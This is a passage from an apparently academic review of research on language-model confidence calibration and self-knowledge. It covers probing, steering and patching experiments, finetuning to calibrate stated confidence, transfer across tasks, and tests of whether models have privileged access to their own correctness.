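Post-training made more difference when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, it raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84–0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.85 to about 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. So post-training seems to have mainly made existing information easier to read rather than added new information, which is close to how Donoway and colleagues define eliciting an ability. Part of the gain may also come from the format, because Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's turn in a conversation, and post-trained models have had more training on that format than base models have.

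Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had lower probe error than their base versions at all seven sizes, but the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B had slightly higher error than Wu and Wei's formula predicts for a base model of its size.

The rise across pretraining checkpoints reflects the model learning facts as much as any ability to judge its own reliability. A model that has never learned where Bruce Darnell served can't represent whether the statement about him is true.

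### Three ways to test whether the model uses a signal

All of this evidence concerns what a probe can read. Showing that the model itself relies on the information requires an intervention.

**Steering** starts with two groups of examples, such as answers that the model rated as certain and answers that it rated as hopeless. The researcher averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction $v$. While the model processes a new example, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to its activation $h$:

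$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

If the stated confidence rises when $\alpha$ is positive and falls when $\alpha$ is negative, something at that point in the network affects confidence.

**Patching** tests whether one activation is enough to restore a behaviour. The researcher runs the model normally and saves its activations, then runs it again with part of the input scrambled so that the output changes. In a third run, the researcher keeps the input scrambled but puts one saved activation back in its original place. The more this restores the original output, the more of the relevant information that activation contains.

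**Swapping** means copying an activation from the model's run on one question into the same place in its run on another. If the activation encodes confidence, the second question's confidence rating should move towards the first's, even though the second question's text hasn't changed.

### When does a model work out the confidence it states?

Kumaran and colleagues used all three methods to compare two accounts of verbalized confidence. On one account, a model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by looking back at the question and answer. On the other, the model evaluates its answer as it finishes answering, stores that evaluation, and retrieves it when asked.

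The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model first answered trivia questions. A second prompt repeated each question and the model's answer, started a new line, listed ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

The experiments depend on the newline character right after the answer. In this kind of network, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the newline can't reflect a later request for confidence. If changing that activation changes the stated confidence, the information used to state it was present before the request.

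Kumaran and colleagues built their steering direction from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then shifted activations along this direction by 6% or 15% of their usual size. This raised or lowered stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 at the newline, and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, just before the model gives its rating. It had no effect at the control position, the token just after the newline.

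Patching gave the same order. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages dropped stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the newline's activation at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's brought back none.

The swap experiment replaced the newline activation in 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence trials. An activation taken from another question also carries information about that question's content, which could itself disturb the rating. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared swaps between high- and low-confidence questions with control swaps between questions of similar confidence. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Both changes were larger than those in the control swaps, and the effect peaked at layer 26.

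They also blocked the final colon from attending to particular earlier tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking attention to the newline changed about 21%. This is good evidence against the idea that the model works everything out at the end.

However, tokens other than the newline also store the confidence signal. In the longer prompt, hiding the newline from every later token changed the rating in only about 20% of cases, while hiding the last token of the answer changed it in 50%.

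The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. That could lead the model to start checking the answer before it is asked for a rating. The experiments show that the signal exists before the request, but not that it forms whenever the model answers a question in ordinary conversation.

The main findings held for a numerical confidence scale, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. They also mostly held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. But in Magistral, replacing the newline's activation with an average had no more effect than replacing the control token's, probably because the reasoning text before the newline contained the same information.

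### How much do token probabilities explain?

The probabilities that Gemma gives to its answers predict its stated confidence poorly, which suggests that the confidence is not just a report of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues took six measures from each answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question than these probabilities capture.

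Some of the unexplained variance is probably specific to the prompt. When Gemma rated the same answers under two different prompts, the ratings correlated at 0.63, so each set explains only about 40% of the variance in the other. Activations taken from the second prompt can predict both that prompt's particular effects on the ratings and any assessment of the answer that holds across prompts.

A richer evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma's average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for its stated confidence. So its stated confidence didn't fully convey even a simple signal available from its output probabilities. GPT-3's finetuned confidence had a similar shortcoming on arithmetic questions with a single right answer.

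Interventions at the token just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word, did not change Gemma's stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory implies that a calibrated base model can estimate its semantic confidence at this point. Gemma may have such an estimate, but it doesn't seem to use it when it states its confidence.

The swap experiment can't show what the stored signal represents. Questions that a model rates with low confidence tend to be hard, so the newline's activation could contain something like "this is an obscure question" rather than a judgment of the answer. Under either interpretation, swapping it into another question would lower the rating.

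Another problem with using these results to support the elicitation hypothesis is that none of the models was a base model. Kumaran and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Magistral is a post-trained reasoning model. Post-training could have taught these models to form the signal, or to express in words a signal they already had. Running the same experiments on Gemma's base version, with a few examples in the prompt to show the format, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

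### Can a feature of the base model control the chat model?

A more direct test is to find a feature in a base model and check whether the chat version depends on it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) does this for a simpler kind of self-knowledge, whether a model recognizes the person or thing a question is about.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and many have a meaning that people can recognize. The autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models were trained on activations from the base versions.

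Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of entities in a group that activate the feature. To find general features, the researchers chose those whose lowest score across entity types was highest. The resulting "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

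These features worked across all four entity types, unlike most of the uncertainty directions Cohen and colleagues found. The feature for unknown entities also activated more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the base model's feature for unknown entities to the chat model's activations raised refusals to almost 100%. It could also make the chat model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the feature for known entities reduced refusals slightly and could make the chat model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

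The push was about twice the size of the activation, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used at most 15% of the activation's size in their main experiments. A push that strong might disrupt a model in many ways, so Ferrando and colleagues compared it with equally strong pushes along ten random features. Their other test is more convincing because it adds nothing to the activations. They altered the chat model's weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

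This is probably the clearest case of elicitation inside a network. The Gemma 2 chat model learned to refuse in post-training, when Google finetuned it on data that encouraged it to refuse rather than make things up. But refusal depends on the unknown-entity feature, which was already in the base model. The feature also has an evident use there. When a prompt asks for facts, it reduces how much later parts of the network attend to the entity's name, and they normally retrieve facts about the entity through that attention.

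Qian and colleagues had found something comparable for truthfulness. They took a steering direction from a checkpoint halfway through Amber's pretraining and applied it to AmberChat, the finetuned version. The share of answers that a judge model rated truthful rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% using a direction from AmberChat itself. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 37% to 34%. The result shows that finetuning left intact a direction from much earlier in training, though a direction that makes answers more truthful isn't necessarily a confidence signal.

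In 2025 Anthropic reported a related mechanism in its chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends to refuse by default, and "known entity" features suppress this tendency, according to a summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* gives the example of Michael Batkin, an invented person. Claude declined to answer a question about him, but began to make things up after the researchers added signals of familiarity to its activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been post-trained, so this result can't show which parts of the mechanism came from pretraining.

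A model can recognize an entity without having calibrated confidence in its answers about it. The known feature might distinguish a famous player from an invented one, but a calibrated model also has to assign 90% confidence to one answer about the famous player and 60% to another. The model can also recognize a name and be wrong about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* tested the model in Arabic, where it confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering works there too, so the features evidently depend on whether the model has something to recall, not on whether what it recalls is true.

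## How much does finetuning have to teach, and how far does it carry over?

A chat model's refusals can depend on a feature that its base model already had. Under the middle version of the elicitation hypothesis, stated confidence works the same way. If so, a small number of training examples should be enough to calibrate it, and the gains should carry over to new subjects and new ways of asking. If the rival view is right, a small number of examples should not be enough, and the gains should not carry over.

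Most of the experiments below start from instruction-tuned models, so they can show that a signal existed before the confidence training, but not that it came from pretraining.

### A thousand marked answers

In 2024, researchers finetuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to predict whether the models' own answers were right. They argued that prompting alone doesn't give good calibration, and wanted to know how many graded answers finetuning would need. On open-ended versions of MMLU's academic questions, training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and training on 20,000 was only slightly better.

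A thousand labels are too few to cover individual facts, but they could teach a model roughly how accurate it is on each subject. Spread over 50 subjects, they come to 20 per subject, which is enough for a rough estimate.

The researchers also compared a classifier trained on the model's frozen activations with LoRA, which changes the activations themselves. The classifier was good enough for multiple-choice questions, but on open-ended ones it did worse than LoRA combined with a prompt that put the task into words. The scores alone don't show whether LoRA made an existing signal easier to read or built a better predictor.

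The gains carried over fairly well. The training data had almost no questions from the social sciences, yet the finetuned models separated right from wrong answers about as well there as in other fields. Training on multiple-choice questions also helped on open-ended ones with LoRA, but not with the frozen classifier.

To test what the models learned, the researchers ran a control in which they kept the right-or-wrong labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones, so the models could learn only which questions tend to be answered incorrectly. Models trained this way did about as well as the frozen classifier, but significantly worse than those trained on the real answers.

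Supporters of the elicitation hypothesis can point to the small number of labels and the transfer to unfamiliar subjects. Opponents can reply that question difficulty alone was as predictive as the frozen classifier. The remaining gain came from looking at the answer, but a model can check an answer against its knowledge of the subject without any information about its own reliability. In fact, Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B itself did.

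### Training on agreement instead of correctness

In this kind of training, marked answers teach the model to express confidence and to match that confidence to how often it is right. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. They first trained models to predict, from the question alone, how many of 20 sampled answers would agree with the model's main answer, which doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Then they continued training on a small set of questions with the model's actual accuracy on each.

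The finetuning used LoRA and an extra output that gives the model's confidence as a number instead of in words. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The five training datasets include TriviaQA and 2Wiki. Questions in 2Wiki require combining several facts.

| Source of confidence | Questions with correctness labels | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | Average, five training datasets | Average, five new datasets |
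|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 0.902 | 0.554 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Training on agreement | 0 | 0.862 | 0.544 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Training on correctness | 1,000 | 0.688 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Training on agreement, then correctness | 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Training on correctness | about 560,000 | 0.890 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.858 |

With both stages, 1,000 labelled questions gave about 98% of the AUROC that 560,000 gave without the first stage. (Each label summarizes 20 sampled answers, so as with the 160 requests in the judge experiment, the count understates how much information the model received.)

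The averages include two very different results. On TriviaQA, training on agreement alone reached an AUROC of 0.862, and the correctness labels added only 0.013, which is close to what the middle version predicts. On 2Wiki, agreement among samples barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and the labels raised AUROC from 0.544 to 0.821. Rescaling the model's confidence can't produce that gain, so the model must have learned from the labels to rank its answers differently.

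Ni and colleagues found a similar gain on ParaRel, a dataset of templated questions, where AUROC rose from 0.621 to 0.843. The model may have learned which types of question it usually gets wrong, as the rival view holds, or the labels may have directed it to an internal signal better than agreement. The gains on the five new datasets show that what it learned wasn't tied to individual datasets, though most of the questions in all ten came from Wikipedia and had the same free-form format.

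MMLU was a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. Models trained only on correctness did worse on it than models first trained on agreement, even with all 560,000 labels. This is better evidence for the elicitation hypothesis than the saving in labels, because training on agreement apparently gave the models something that carried over to a new format and that they did not get from correctness labels alone.

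However, the models needed substantial training to learn to report agreement. They kept improving as Ni and colleagues added more questions to the first stage, although the gains slowed. Freezing the model and training only the extra output gave worse results than LoRA, so a linear readout of the last layer wasn't enough to estimate the model's own agreement accurately. In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a calibrated base model can easily estimate this quantity, but the theory doesn't cover instruction-tuned models like these.

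### What correctness labels add

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, relied much less on correctness. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured what share matched the most common answer. Then they measured the model's accuracy at each level of agreement and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. If answers with 90% agreement were right half the time, the model learned to say about 50% for them.

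Correctness therefore entered the training only through one curve from agreement to accuracy. This is the relabelling of model B, applied to the training targets. Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on the uncorrected agreement scores, which shows what the curve contributed:

| Question set | AUROC before | AUROC, raw agreement | AUROC, corrected | ECE before | ECE, raw agreement | ECE, corrected |
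|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The correction had no significant effect on AUROC but removed most of the remaining calibration error. Nearly all the discrimination came from the model's agreement with itself, and correctness labels only set the scale of the confidence scores. This result matches the middle version of the hypothesis more clearly than any other in this literature.

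Giving every answer a confidence of about 15% would have achieved most of the drop in ECE on GSM8K, from 0.75 to 0.04. GPT-4.1-mini originally gave almost every answer a confidence between 85% and 95%, so with an ECE of 0.75, it must have got only about 10 to 20% of the problems right. The rise in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76 is more informative, because giving every answer the same confidence can't produce it.

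The labels improved discrimination a great deal in Ni and colleagues' experiment but not in this one. The two results are compatible because Ni and colleagues gave the model a separate accuracy figure for each question. From those figures, the model could learn what the questions it does badly on have in common, which it couldn't learn from a single curve.

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, with 100 samples per question and five verbal labels from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". On questions about social situations, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.545 from simply asking for its confidence and 0.601 from grouping 20 sampled answers by meaning. The 0.18 gain over grouping suggests that finetuning does more than teach the model to report the spread of its answers.

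Some of this lead may be noise reduction, since a model that trains on noisy targets for many questions can average the noise out. When Ni and colleagues took only two samples per question, agreement between the samples had an AUROC of 0.680, and the model trained on it reached 0.707. A gain that small can't account for the whole lead. But the large lead may not be typical. With a different model, Ministral-8B, Hager and colleagues' lead over grouped samples was only about 0.03 on each of two question sets.

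### A training set needs wrong answers

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a failure that shows how much the choice of training examples matters. The preregistered plan was to finetune Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, with targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. It excluded every question where the most common answer was wrong, to avoid training the model on false answers.

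Leaving out 893 questions removed nearly all the low targets. The finetuned model learned to output 95% almost regardless of the question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. After the questions were restored, AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The run with the restored questions wasn't part of the original plan, so its result needs replication.

A probe on the original model's activations had reached 0.837, so finetuning on 2,000 questions brought out much, but not all, of the readable information. The finetuned model was also poorly calibrated. It wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%, because about 85% of the training questions had targets at those extremes. Its "95%" answers were right 77% of the time and its "5%" answers 22% of the time, giving an ECE of about 0.18. Finetuning also lowered its trivia accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%, which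 should not have happened if finetuning only connected an existing signal to words.

### Training a model to state what a probe reads

If a model has an internal signal but doesn't express it, one can read the signal with a probe and train the model to state the result. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) did this with eight instruction-tuned models from four families, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of the eight, linear probes predicted which answers were right with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88. Yet the models' stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%.

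LoRA finetuning used the probe's output for each question as the target. Afterwards, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the discrimination of stated confidence was 91% to 115% of the probe's. If the middle version is right, this figure should be close to 100%.

Correctness labels still mattered because the probe was trained on them. But a linear probe could teach the model only what was already easy to read. The 115% suggests that some models did slightly better than the probe, perhaps by using information it missed.

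Models with about 70 billion parameters were harder to train. Even with two stages of training, finetuning closed only 66% of the gap between stated confidence and the probe, and only when the study used the model's probabilities for the different confidence values rather than the single value it wrote. Larger models evidently aren't always better at self-assessment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a finetuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters got the highest discrimination score of any model tested, including proprietary ones that answered far more questions correctly.

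*Making LLMs Say What They Know* also used activation patching to find where the change took effect. Patching at the position where the model states its confidence altered that confidence and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Patching in the middle of the question had no effect. This fits the idea of a routing problem, in which the information existed but didn't reach the place where the model reports it. The results don't show which components do the routing, and they don't rule out that the routed signal represents the difficulty of the question.

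In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) found that probes were better calibrated when they used a model's activations from after its answer instead of before it. Kale then trained a simple predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the earlier activations, without changing the model. The predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration and also worked on other datasets in the same domain, such as a different set of factual questions. So some of the information a probe can get from the activations after an answer is already predictable before the answer starts.

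### From trivia to other subjects

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran the first large test of transfer with their P(IK) training, which started from Anthropic's base models. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then finetuned the model to predict these labels from the question.

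The 52-billion-parameter model learned to do this very well on new trivia questions. The table shows its results on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone, and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, short Python programs and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
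|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic results look like model B on a new set of questions. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems extremely well, but its Brier score was poor until it had also trained on arithmetic, which suggests that the ranking carried over without the scale. But arithmetic problems can differ visibly in difficulty, so a general sense of what is hard might have been enough to rank them.

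The LAMBADA results are much worse for the hypothesis. An AUROC of 0.606 is not far above chance, and a Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%. The trivia-trained model gave low values to nearly everything. Training on LAMBADA itself raised AUROC to 0.853, so the information was there to learn. If the trivia training had found one general signal of "I know this", the model should still have ranked its LAMBADA answers well. Perhaps it found a signal specific to recalling facts, which has little to do with guessing the next word of a story.

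More varied training also helped on GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 although the training included no such problems. Training on several tasks may have pushed the model towards a more general signal. But one of the new tasks was arithmetic, which would also help a model that was only judging difficulty to recognize hard math problems. Its confidence on GSM8K was unreliable in both cases, mostly too low after trivia training and too high after training on four tasks.

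Kadavath and colleagues found a more surprising kind of transfer when they added information to the prompt. Their 52-billion-parameter model gave itself an 18% chance of correctly answering "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, this estimate, called P(IK), rose to 78%, even though the model had been trained to estimate P(IK) only on questions without such articles. In mathematics problems, partial solutions raised P(IK) more when they revealed more of the answer, and hints copied from other problems lowered it.

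A model relying on a fixed list of hard subjects couldn't produce this result, because the question and its subject stayed the same. A model that judged difficulty more flexibly could, since any capable reader can see that a question is easy when the answer is printed above it. The experiment therefore rules out only the fixed list, which is the simplest form of the rival view.

Steyvers and colleagues tested transfer with verbalized confidence, using GPT-4.1-mini trained on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together:

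| New question set | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC rose on all three sets, by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 on new questions from the subjects used in training. ECE got worse on TruthfulQA and remained around 0.2 on the others. As in the P(IK) experiments, the ranking carried over to new subjects better than the scale did, which fits the middle version. But only a modest part of the gain in ranking carried over, which fits the rival view. *Rewarding Doubt*, which trains stated confidence by reinforcement learning with a logarithmic scoring rule, reports that better calibration carries over to unseen tasks.

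Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracks output consistency on inputs far from the training data. That would explain this mixture, since the part that carries over would be a signal the model already had.

### From rating one question to comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also used a second task, in which the model saw two questions and picked the one it was more likely to answer correctly. If a model has an internal confidence for each question and has learned to report it, this task should be easy, because the model only has to compare two values and choose the larger. Training on either task should then improve performance on the other.

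Models trained to compare questions became better at comparing, but the improvement didn't carry over to their numerical confidence. On the three new question sets, the AUROC of that confidence changed by −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.01). Training on numerical confidence had raised AUROC by 0.05 on the same sets, a gain that the interval excludes. Conversely, models trained to rate single questions became slightly worse at picking the question with the higher agreement among samples.

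Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate routines for ratings and comparisons instead of two ways of expressing one signal. That counts against the simplest account of elicitation, in which finetuning finds the signal and the model can then express it in any form. However, GPT-4.1-mini did better on new subjects when trained on both tasks at once than when trained on either alone. In Llama-3.1-70B, joint training improved the ratings but produced worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

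But one result from before finetuning suggests that GPT-4.1-mini could already rank problems by how likely it was to get them right. On GSM8K, its numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. Yet given one problem it would get right and one it would get wrong, it picked the one it would get right 75% of the time. After finetuning on numerical confidence, its AUROC was 0.76. The 75% and the 0.76 measure nearly the same thing, so the model seems to have lacked only a way to put its ranking into numbers. However, the pairs may have been easier to tell apart than random ones, and the initial gap between numerical confidence and pairwise choices was much smaller on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA.

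*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) found transfer where Steyvers and colleagues didn't. It used Llama-3.1-8B to test a version of the elicitation hypothesis, in which models already have an internal structure for weak self-evaluation and later training routes it into confidence reports and decisions.

One of its two tasks was a Delegate Game, a format that *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes. The model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The model never has to state a probability, but it can only play well if it can predict to some extent when it will be wrong.

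Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on these decisions also improved its stated confidence, even though the training labels were only "answer" or "delegate". The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty over the answer options better than chance. Instruction tuning and LoRA finetuning each improved the match.

The paper also found that, after training, a linear probe could read more of the model's uncertainty about its answer from the activations at the point where it reports confidence. The directions that represent reported confidence aligned with those that represent certainty about the answer. Changing the activations along such directions changed the reported confidence but had little effect on accuracy.

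The two results may differ because the tasks require different things of the model. To decide whether to delegate, it judges one question at a time, in effect giving a confidence rating with only two levels. Comparing requires it to keep two questions apart and weigh one against the other. A model could learn to read a shared signal at the end of a single question and still be unable to retrieve it for two earlier ones. In that case the signal would be general, but the model would have to learn how to use it separately for each kind of output.

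They also measured success differently. The Llama-3.1-8B experiments compared stated confidence with the model's own uncertainty over the answer options, while Steyvers and colleagues scored numerical confidence by whether the answers were right. If a model is firmly wrong about many questions, its stated confidence can move closer to its own uncertainty without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues also changed both the subject and the task, so a small gain that would have survived a change of task alone could have disappeared.

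A separate study of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct makes the wiring explanation more plausible. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found directions in the activations that track uncertainty on factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model must have other ways to make the decision. Steyvers and colleagues' Llama model is closely related and the same size, so it probably has similar directions. A direct test would train one model on delegating and another on comparing, with the same questions, and then check whether both use these directions.

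## Does the model know about itself, or only which questions are hard?

Finetuned confidence carries over to new subjects to some extent, but a general sense of which questions are hard would carry over too. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to its answer about the capital of France and 30% to its answer about who won a minor chess tournament in 1953. Both figures may be well calibrated, but anyone could guess that the second question is harder without knowing anything about the model. This is the most serious objection to the elicitation hypothesis, because a model's confidence could score well on every measure discussed so far and still contain no information about the model itself.

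Researchers try to answer this question by looking for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer can't get from its questions and answers.

### How the test works, and how it can mislead

The standard test compares a target model with a second model, the observer. Researchers train both on a record of which questions the target got right, then have both predict the target's results on new questions. If the target predicts better than the observer, it may be drawing on its own internal state as well as the record.

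A stronger model may predict better regardless of whose answers it is predicting, since it knows more of the right answers. One remedy is to run the test in both directions. Let $a_{ij}$ be the AUROC when model $i$ predicts model $j$. The average self-advantage is then

$$\frac{a_{11}+a_{22}}{2}-\frac{a_{12}+a_{21}}{2}$$

If model 1 is simply the better predictor by 0.05, that adds 0.05 to both $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$ and cancels out. Any difference in how easy the two models' errors are to predict also cancels out.

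Models also tend to fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, about double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models agreed more often. This overlap can hide privileged access. If an observer and a target model are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, an observer that perfectly predicted its own results could use the same predictions for the target and be 80% accurate, with no information about the target.

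### Two models predicting each other

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers ran this test in their P(IK) experiments, using two 12-billion-parameter base models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model 1's data was four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model 2's was one copy of that dataset mixed with lower-quality web text. This kept the models similar in ability but gave them different gaps in knowledge.

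The researchers finetuned each model on its own trivia results, then looked at the test questions that only one of them got right (650 for model 1 and 826 for model 2). Each model's average P(IK) was slightly higher on the questions that only it got right. Model 1 averaged 0.463 on those questions and 0.408 on the ones that only model 2 got right, while model 2 averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on model 1's. But the two models were also finetuned on different labels, which could explain the gap.

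A second experiment removed that problem by finetuning both models on both records. Both models then predicted model 1's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For model 2's results, model 2 scored 0.872 and model 1 scored 0.846. On average, the models' advantage in predicting their own results was about 0.013.

*Generalized Correctness Models* repeated the test on much larger post-trained models. It finetuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 MMLU questions to predict their own results and each other's, and concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. For predictions from the question alone, it mainly reports accuracy. Llama3-70B predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's results with 78.2% accuracy.

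These accuracies say very little, because Llama3-70B gets about 78% of MMLU questions right. Predicting "right" every time would have scored about the same. The paper's appendix also gives AUROCs, which are more informative. The table shows the average self-advantage for each pair of models, calculated from the published scores:

| Models | What the predictor sees | Predicting itself | Predicting the other | Self-advantage |
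|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two 12B base models | Question | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

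When the predictor sees only the question, all four self-advantages are positive but tiny. The appendix gives two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself from the question alone, 0.719 and 0.730, so runs can differ by as much as the advantages themselves. The data are compatible with either no privileged access or a little.

When the predictor also sees the answer, models are slightly worse at judging their own answers than each other's. One plausible reason is that whatever led a model to a wrong answer also leads it to accept that answer when judging it. Another is that Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger model, is especially good at spotting a weaker model's mistakes, and averaging the two directions wouldn't fully remove this advantage. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B scored 0.788 on its own answers.

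Stronger models can be better at predicting correctness even without finetuning. In a comparison of five models, Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of each of the other four models' answers better than that model did.

The paper then trained a single Qwen3-8B model on the records of eight models, including its own. It predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct more accurately (AUROC 0.867) than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (0.835), though it also had about eight times as many examples. It reached 0.876 on answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Most of what these predictors learn therefore applies to language models in general. However, the predictors could see the answers, so part of their skill comes from knowing which answers are right.

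### Questions on which the models differ

Ashuach and colleagues argue that earlier tests missed privileged access because the models agreed with each other. They used linear probes instead of finetuning. Each probe was applied to a model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer, to predict whether the target model would answer correctly. They compared probes on the target's own activations with probes on other models' activations, first for three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and later for Qwen3-32B.

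Any two of the three smaller models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the full question sets, probes on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage. Gemma-2-9B was a partial exception, but its activations were also the best at predicting the other models' results, so they were probably just more informative in general.

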